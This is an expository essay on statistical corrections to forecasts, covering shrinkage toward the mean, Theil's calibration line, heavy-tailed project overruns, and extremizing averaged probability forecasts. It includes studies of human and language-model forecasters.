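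Clemente's earlier seasons had shown that he was exceptional, but the formula used only the 45 at-bats. Efron and Morris suggest limiting how far any estimate can move, to protect such players. With a limit of about 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's prediction is 0.351, much closer to the actual 0.346. The limit also lowers the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.6 times that of the raw estimate to 1.5 times, while keeping about 80% of the expected reduction in error. In this test, however, it raised the total squared error to about 5.8, partly because it also limited the correction for Munson. A looser limit gave about 4.5, better than the original formula.

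### Getting the weight from the data

Efron and Morris show that the James–Stein formula is closely related to the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. If the true values follow a normal distribution around p with variance T², and the noise has a variance of 1, the right weight is

T² / (T² + 1) = 1 − 1 / (1 + T²).

T² is unknown, but we can use the data to estimate 1 + T², the variance of the raw estimates. In the James–Stein formula, (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + T²). Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the cases instead of requiring it in advance.

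Having to estimate the weight makes the correction somewhat less accurate. With k cases and a known group mean, the formula achieves on average (k − 2)/k of the ideal weight's reduction in squared error. When the group mean must also be estimated, the share is (k − 3)/k, which is 25% for four cases and 83% for 18.

Empirical Bayes can also handle estimates with different amounts of noise. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), a paper on online experiments, gives the standard version. This version uses the same weight formula as the correction for the optimizer's curse, with each case's own noise variance.

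Efron and Morris applied a similar method to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more infections than expected for the ages of the people tested, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The correction reduced the excess to 3.5% and moved the city from 1st place to 12th. The city with the second-highest rate was 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, so the correction lowered it only to 19%. Efron and Morris had no true infection rates to check these estimates against, so the example doesn't show whether the correction improved accuracy.

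The method treats all cases as draws from one distribution. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* argues that online experiments often violate this assumption because they differ too much from each other. Choosing a reference group for software projects presents the same difficulty.

### Correcting a forecaster's past errors

Businesses often have only one forecast for each month's sales, but many months of past forecasts and results. In 1966 the econometrician Henri Theil proposed using such records to correct new forecasts. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, a doctoral thesis, explains how Theil split the average squared error into three parts:

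average squared error = (mean of results − mean of forecasts)² + (SD of forecasts − r × SD of results)² + (1 − r²) × variance of results,

where r is the correlation between forecasts and results. The first part comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The second is zero when the forecasts vary by the right amount, which is r times as much as the results. The third is random error, which no straight-line correction can remove.

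To eliminate the first two parts, the forecaster fits a least-squares line to past results, with the forecasts as the predictor, and puts each new forecast into the equation. Suppose a sales manager's forecasts average 110, the results average 100, both have a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.6. The three parts are then 100, 64 and 256. The fitted line is

corrected forecast = 34 + 0.6 × forecast,

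so a forecast of 150 becomes 124. If the manager's habits don't change, the average squared error falls from 420 to 256, or by 39%.

The slope of Theil's line is the calibration slope, which De Bondt and Thaler also estimated for security analysts. When the slope is above 1, the correction moves forecasts away from the mean, as some probability forecasts require. Theil's correction therefore does more than move forecasts toward the mean, and a gain from it may come partly from removing general optimism or pessimism.

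The correction can never increase the average squared error on the forecasts used to fit the line, so only new forecasts can show whether it works. The studies that Blanc reviews had mixed results. Elgers and colleagues corrected 6,302 yearly earnings forecasts by analysts and significantly reduced the average squared error. Shaffer corrected 33 quarterly forecasts by one economic expert and reduced the average squared error by nearly 25%. But when Bohara and colleagues tested the correction on new forecasts of four American economic indicators, it substantially increased the errors for all four. Blanc points out that each of these forecasts was already an average across 50 to 60 people, so there was probably less bias to remove. All four indicators also had clear trends, which make the fitted line unreliable.

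*Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (Goodwin, 1997) reports a laboratory experiment that also showed the effect of trends and noise. Goodwin applied the correction to forecasts that 100 people had made by extrapolating series of past values. The correction worked best on noisy series and seriously reduced accuracy on some others. A version that gave more weight to recent forecasts never significantly reduced accuracy.

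### Correct or combine?

*Correct or combine?* (Goodwin, 2000) compared Theil's correction with another way to improve a person's forecast, which is to average it with one from a statistical model. Blanc's summary of the correction's results in this paper and an earlier one by Goodwin covers sales forecasts from three companies in different industries, over up to 42 months. The correction made forecasts more accurate at two of the companies, but the improvement was statistically significant at only one. Goodwin also estimated that the correction could have cut the costs of producing too much or too little by 26 to 54%, depending on how much worse one mistake was than the other.

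Blanc then made the same comparison on a much larger scale, using cash flow forecasts by financial managers at 41 subsidiaries of a multinational company. The data contain 175 monthly series, each covering six years. Blanc fitted a separate line for each series and each number of months ahead, using only results the company would have had at the time, and tested the lines on the final year.

The table shows the median change in average squared error compared with the managers' own forecasts. The last column is for ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates a series from its past values and errors.

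| Type of series | Number of series | Theil's correction | Best correction after adjusting for trend or season | Simple average with the ARIMA forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend or season | 42 | −24% | −17% | −15% |
| Trend | 73 | +1% | −8% | −11% |
| Season | 15 | +3% | +3% | −16% |
| Trend and season | 45 | 0% | −20% | −30% |

The original correction helped only when the series had no trend or seasonal pattern. In those series, the fitted lines had very low slopes, so the corrected forecasts were mostly close to the long-run mean. The managers' forecasts therefore added little to what the company could have learned from past averages. When a series has a trend, its past mean is a poor guide to next month's value, so the correction needs a different target. Blanc improved the forecasts for these series by first removing the trend, or by correcting forecast changes instead of levels.

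Averaging with the ARIMA forecast reduced the median error for all four types of series. It also doesn't require estimating the managers' past biases. A different statistical model did better on two types of series but raised the median error by 85% on the seasonal ones.

The table shows medians, so the correction did worse than that for half the series, and it greatly increased the errors for some. The column for the best correction is also slightly too favourable, because it shows whichever of three versions turned out best. Many of the 113,400 forecasts Blanc counts are repeats. The managers made at most five different forecasts for any month, and Blanc got nine by reusing each one until the next arrived.

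Blanc also tried to allow for changes in the managers' habits. Unlike in Goodwin's experiment, giving recent forecasts more weight had no clear benefit once the trends had been accounted for. Searching the records for sudden changes in bias and refitting the line around them made the corrections significantly worse for every type of series. Blanc attributes this to false alarms, which leave fewer past forecasts for fitting the line.

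### Online experiments, repeated

Technology companies test changes to their products by showing them to a random sample of users. They usually launch the changes with the best results, so the measured gains from those changes tend to be too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested two corrections on 167 such experiments at Meta. The company had run each experiment twice, testing the same change on a new sample the second time, so the researchers could use the first result to predict the second.

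The first correction, global shrinkage, is ordinary empirical Bayes. It pulls each measured effect toward zero, using a variance of true effects estimated from past experiments. Its weakness is that it takes the same share off every equally noisy result, including the rare change that really does have a large effect. The researchers' own method, hybrid shrinkage, therefore gives each experiment a separate prior variance:

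prior variance = (measured effect² + variance of true effects) / 4.

Suppose true effects and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Global shrinkage then halves every result, turning a measured gain of 1% into 0.5% and a gain of 5% into 2.5%. Hybrid shrinkage reduces small effects more and large ones less, turning the same gains into 0.33% and 4.3%.

| Prediction of the second result | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Change |
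|---|---|---|
| First result, uncorrected | 0.128 | |
| Global shrinkage | 0.112 | −12% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.101 | −21% |

The second result contains noise too, and no correction to the first can remove it. These percentages therefore probably understate how close the corrected estimates are to the true effects.

The test is among the best available for a correction to selected results because it used new data and many cases. But Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, do not explain how the company chose which experiments to repeat, and they give no margin of error for the differences between the methods. They also omit the simplest comparison, predicting no effect for every experiment. In the software and baseball data, predicting the mean for every case produced much or all of the gain. If most changes at Meta have almost no effect, predicting zero might do well there too.

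Mudd and colleagues also point out that shrinkage cannot undo every kind of selection. A correct prior is enough to correct the estimate when a company tests many different changes and launches the best one. But if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the successful runs, their average will still be too high after shrinkage, because the evidence against the change has been discarded. The company would have to include the failed runs or model how it selected the successful ones.

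### How much data the weights need

Efron has written that empirical Bayes methods need many similar problems to work well, and that such data were rare before the 1990s. Blanc's lines each used up to about 60 months of results. Meta's prior came from past experiments, but the researchers don't report how many. The detailed software tests had only 16 to 20 projects.

The batting test was no larger, with 18 players, and its weight was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 0.6. If all the players had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a sum of squares of about 17, close to the actual 19. Any weight in that interval would still have cut the total squared error by more than half, because luck affects results over 45 at-bats so much that almost any large move toward the mean helps.

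More data matter when the original forecasts are already good. Fitting Theil's line adds some error, because the slope and the intercept come from a limited sample. If forecasts and results follow a joint normal distribution, the line reduces the expected squared error on new cases only if

removable error / random error > 2(n − 1) / (n(n − 3)),

where n is the number of past cases and the removable error is the sum of the first two parts of Theil's equation. When forecasts have the same mean and spread as results, the left side is (1 − r)/(1 + r). The last column of the table gives the correlation above which a fitted line would do more harm than good.

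| Past cases | Removable error needed, as a share of random error | Highest correlation at which the line helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.59 |
| 16 | 14% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.80 |
| 60 | 3% | 0.93 |
| 167 | 1% | 0.98 |

The two main data sets in the 2003 software paper had correlations of 0.3 and 0.7, both below the limit. If the true correlation in the first were 0.3, a line fitted to its 16 projects would reduce expected squared error by 26% compared with the uncorrected analogues, but by only 2% compared with the group mean. If the true correlation in the second were 0.7, a line fitted to its 20 projects would have a far lower error than the group mean, but only about 5% lower than the analogues. With 60 projects, that 5% would rise to 12%.

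## When does pulling estimates toward a mean make them worse?

A regression correction can make estimates worse even when the forecaster has plenty of records to calculate it from. It does so if the estimates were already cautious enough, and it may do so if the group mean is out of date or depends on a few enormous results. An average of several people's probability forecasts often needs the opposite adjustment, closer to 0% or 100%, because it tends to be more cautious than their combined evidence warrants.

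### Correcting a cautious forecast

Suppose a company's projects take 1,000 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 400. A manager's first impressions of new projects have the same mean and spread, and their correlation with the results is 0.5, so the right shrinkage weight is 0.5. The manager applies this weight and forecasts 1,400 hours for a project that first looked like 1,800. If an analyst then applies the weight again, the forecast falls to 1,200, which is 200 hours too low on average for such projects.

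| Forecast | Project that looks like 1,800 hours | Average squared error, all projects |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | 1,800 | 160,000 |
| Corrected once | 1,400 | 120,000 |
| Corrected twice | 1,200 | 130,000 |
| Group mean for every project | 1,000 | 160,000 |

The second correction loses a share r² of what the first one gained, where r is the correlation between impressions and results. That share is a quarter at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9, although the first correction gains little at 0.9.

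Many forecasters will have allowed for regression only in part. If their forecasts have a calibration slope of b and are right on average, applying a weight of w changes the removable squared error from

(1 − b)² × variance of forecasts to (w − b)² × variance of forecasts.

A weight w below 1 therefore helps only if the slope b is below (1 + w)/2. For example, moving forecasts halfway to the mean helps only if their slope is below 0.75. If the slope is 0.9, moving them halfway makes the removable error 16 times as large.

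Some forecasters do start out too cautious, like the people in Ganzach's review who could easily see the average outcome.

### A mean that is out of date

When a company learns to work faster or its sales grow, the average of its past results becomes a poor target. Whether pulling forecasts toward it makes them worse depends on whether they already reflect the change.

When a team gets better tools, estimates copied from its old projects are too high on average. Pulling those estimates toward the old projects' mean doesn't change their average, but it can still reduce the errors due to luck. A manager who knows about the better tools, however, may forecast the new average correctly, and pulling that manager's forecasts toward the old mean makes them too high on average.

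Pulling forecasts toward an old mean helps only if the mean has since moved by less than one standard deviation of the forecasts. This assumes that the forecasts are right on average and that the weight w on each forecast is correct. If the mean has moved by D, the average squared error that using the current mean would remove is (1 − w)² × the variance of the forecasts before the correction and (1 − w)² × D² after it.

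For example, suppose a shop's sales grow by 10 units a month, and the manager's forecasts allow for this growth but vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 100 units. The midpoint of the last 24 months is 12.5 months before next month, so the average for that period is 125 units below next month's expected sales. Pulling the forecast toward that average makes the error larger. The average of the last 12 months is only 65 units too low, so pulling the forecast toward it still helps.

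A forecaster can remove a steady trend before correcting, as Blanc did with the cash flow forecasts. A sudden change is harder to handle because few results come after it. If a company has finished 50 projects with its old tools and five with the new ones, the average of the five is a better target than the average of the 50 only if the change moved the mean by more than about 0.4 standard deviations of the results. For smaller changes, chance variation in the five new results causes more error than using the outdated average.

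### Regression to the tail

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns on large projects, argues that some kinds of project have no stable mean to return to. In the IT University of Copenhagen's Danish article on this research, *Ny forskning fra Bent Flyvbjerg peger på mangelfuld risikovurdering af it-projekter*, he describes "regression to the tail" as the opposite of regression to the mean. By this he means that future IT projects will bring larger overruns than any so far.

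The argument rests on the finding that overruns follow a power law. In the simplest version, the Pareto distribution, the chance that an overrun exceeds x is

(m / x)^α,

where m is the smallest overrun the distribution covers and α describes the tail. The smaller α is, the more common enormous overruns are. If α is above 1, the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of a growing set of projects keeps drifting upward as ever larger overruns join it.

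*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project and finds an α of 1 or less only for IT. Percival's summary of the research, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the figure as 0.92. About 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, which is near the middle for the types compared, but those projects overrun by an average of 453%.

With an α of 0.92, an overrun above any given level in the tail has a 53% chance of being at least twice that level. On a bell curve, a value more than three standard deviations above the mean has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being more than six above it. A company's worst recorded overrun is therefore a poor guide to how large the next extreme one could be.

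Still, the project after a record overrun will probably have a smaller one, as you would expect from regression toward the mean. If a company has finished 99 comparable projects and their overruns are independent, the next one has only a 1% chance of setting a new record, whatever the distribution. Flyvbjerg's "opposite" is about the long run and how much money to hold in reserve.

Heavy tails make the group mean a bad target. On Percival's figures, the worst 18% of IT projects add about 82 percentage points to the average overrun. A company with records of ten projects has a 14% chance of having none of these among them, and its average will then be far too low. If it has one, its average depends mainly on the size of that overrun. For example, nineteen overruns of 10% and one of 450% average 32%, but without the largest the average is 10%.

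It makes little practical difference whether α is just below or just above 1. The true mean must be finite because no client can pay an unlimited bill, but a sample may still be far too small to estimate it. Halving the typical error of an average normally takes four times as many cases, but it takes about eight times as many when α is 1.5 and about 64 times as many when α is 1.2.

A forecaster can check for this problem by leaving out the largest result and calculating the mean again. If the mean changes a lot, it is safer to pull estimates toward the median. Pulling the logarithms of the estimates toward their mean also works, because very large values have much less influence on it. Both methods predict a typical result, so the company still needs a reserve for rare disasters.

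Flyvbjerg concludes that credible predictions for IT projects are impossible. The figures support this for the average overrun and the worst case, but not for the typical project, since 82% of projects exceed their budgets by at most 50%, if at all. The power law describes overruns, whereas hours per function point may have a thinner tail. Even so, correcting toward the mean can hide an exceptional project. In the 2012 software test, the correction lowered the estimates for projects 19 and 20, which were already much too low.

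### Why averaged probabilities are too cautious

Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters each find a different piece of evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, start at 1. Each forecaster multiplies them by 3 and says 75%, so the average of the two forecasts is also 75%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply by 3 twice, get odds of 9, and say 90%.

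Both forecasters were right to be cautious, given what each of them knew. Averaging keeps their caution even though the group knows more than either member. The remedy is extremizing, which pushes the average away from 50%:

extremized probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the push. This multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a, so an a of 1 changes nothing. With an a of 2, the average of 75% becomes

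0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.5625 / 0.625 = 90%.

In this example, the right a equals the number of forecasters because their evidence doesn't overlap. If they had all read the same news report, the right a would be 1. Real groups are usually somewhere in between, and pushing a forecast too far increases its expected error. Moving a forecast from 75% to 90% reduces the average squared error only if such events happen more than 82.5% of the time.

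Jonathan Baron and colleagues give a second reason for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so a forecaster whose evidence supports 95% can err much further downward than upward. Random errors therefore pull the average forecast toward 50%. The median avoids this problem but is still too cautious when forecasters hold different evidence.

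The formula pushes the average away from 50%, which is the wrong direction if the event was unlikely to begin with. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the two forecasters have the same evidence as before. Each now says 25%, and their combined evidence supports 50%. With a = 2, the formula would instead lower the average from 25% to 10%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes the right direction as away from the prior probability, not toward the nearest extreme.

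Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the argument to forecasts of ordinary quantities and propose moving the average forecast away from the overall mean. Suppose projects take 1,000 hours on average. One developer knows only that the client is difficult, which adds 200 hours, and another knows only that the software has to work with an old database, which adds another 200. Each forecasts 1,200 hours, so the average forecast is also 1,200, but the project should take 1,400. A company that averages its experts' estimates may therefore need to move the result further from the mean, even if each expert allowed for regression correctly.

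### Tests with human forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, the team behind the superforecasters, had more than 2,000 people spend a year estimating the chances of international political events (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012, *The Good Judgment Project*). Extremizing, or pushing the average forecast away from 50%, helped more than giving more weight to people with better test scores or giving less weight to old forecasts.

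Averaging the forecasts and then pushing the result away from 50% worked much better than pushing each forecast before averaging. One reason is that a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so a single overconfident person can ruin the calculation. Taking the median was a close second. Ungar and colleagues found that the results weren't very sensitive to the settings, but they doubted that the same strength of push would suit every problem. They also noted that forecasters who all agree may need no push.

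Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a one-parameter method of combining forecasts on more than 1,300 experts' predictions of 69 geopolitical events. The method was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of such methods, it averages the log-odds and multiplies the average by a factor estimated from the data, and it beat both the mean and the median even though its assumptions about how forecasts are distributed were wrong. The test is smaller than the number of experts suggests, because only 69 outcomes could show whether the forecasts were too cautious.

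Sometimes the average is already too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* combines forecasts with a model that can move the average in either direction. On several public data sets, the model made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and this happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two people with separate evidence say 2% and 30%. Their average is 16%, but multiplying the odds as before gives about 7%, which is below the base rate and closer to it.

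### Do language models' forecasts need stretching?

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), an early report on forecasting with language models, found that they too can be overly cautious. In its system, several copies of a model search the news and forecast the same event, usually ten times in all. Another copy looks into their disagreements, and the system then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%. The researchers think that training on human feedback taught the models to hedge. In one example, a model lowered its forecast that a swimmer would keep a world record for another month from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises, although the record had stood for 14 years.

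The system sets a to √3 (about 1.73), which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues took this value from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test for AI forecasters, the Brier score fell 5.6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. These scores run from 0 to 1, rather than the 0 to 2 used for the superforecasters.

Stretching may not account for all of that gain. The plain average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, while the full system, which includes the copy that settles disagreements, scored 0.1076. That copy alone brought the score to 0.1125, so stretching may have contributed only the remaining 4.4%. When the researchers fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, little more than half the improvement over the plain average.

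A year later, the same stretch made forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. It also tried shrinking each forecast toward the average for a cluster of about seven related questions, such as the chance that the event would not happen. The amount of shrinkage depended on how much the forecasts varied across ten runs of the model.

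| Adjustment to a single forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Replace it with the average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Shrink toward the cluster average, more for noisier forecasts | −1.6% |
| Shrink toward zero | −1.2% |
| Shrink toward the cluster average, equally within a cluster | −0.9% |
| Stretch with an a of √3 | +1.7% |
| Shrink the log-odds toward the cluster average | +2.3% |

The two results may be compatible. The 2025 system stretched a combination of ten forecasts, whereas Yuan and colleagues appear to have stretched single ones. A single forecast depends partly on luck, such as which articles the model happened to find, and luck makes forecasts too extreme. Averaging removes much of the luck but not the model's hedging, so a model's averaged forecasts could need stretching even if its single forecasts need shrinking. But the two studies also used different models and questions,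 and the 2026 paper doesn't report what stretching does to the ten-run average.

The small gains from shrinking are also weak evidence, because the cluster average is an odd value to shrink toward. Consistent forecasts for an event and its opposite average 50%, however unlikely the event is. Shrinking toward zero, which ignores the clusters, did about as well, so some forecasts may have been too high.

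Other tests also don't show whether forecasts should generally be moved toward or away from 50%. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average probabilities that seven model versions gave for football results broadly matched how often those results occurred, with no consistent bias. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's stated chances of solving 87 open mathematical conjectures averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Extremizing with an a of √3 would raise 62% to 70%, and shrinking toward 50% would still leave it far too high. The forecasts were still useful for ranking, since in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one a higher chance. But they concern the model's own ability, which may be harder for it to judge than events in the news.

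### Checking the slope

Comparing past forecasts with their results can show whether to shrink or stretch new ones. For quantities such as hours, a calibration slope below 1 calls for shrinking and a slope above 1 calls for stretching. If a manager has already allowed for regression correctly, the slope for their forecasts will be near 1, and the analyst should not correct them again.

For probabilities, the forecaster fits

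log-odds of the event = c + a × log-odds of the forecast,

where a is the strength of the extremizing formula and c allows for forecasts that are too high or too low overall, or for a base rate other than 50%. Suppose a group gave 100 events a 70% chance and another 100 events a 30% chance. If 80 of the first hundred and 20 of the second happened, a is log(80/20) / log(70/30), or about 1.64, so the forecasts need stretching. If 60 and 40 had happened, a would be 0.48, and they would need shrinking.

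On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the best value of a was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for the median superforecaster, so both needed stretching. But those values were chosen and tested on the same questions, and a later system did worse with a stretch of 1.73. The records used to choose a should therefore come from the same forecaster and the same method of combining forecasts, and the check should be repeated when either changes.

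A small sample may not show whether estimates should be pulled toward the mean or stretched away from it. In the example with 200 forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 1.2 to 2.0, which is enough to justify some stretching. With 20 software projects, a slope of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7, the interval for the slope is about 0.35 to 1.05, so the estimates may need a large correction or none. With 60 projects, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 0.9, which supports a correction but leaves its size uncertain.
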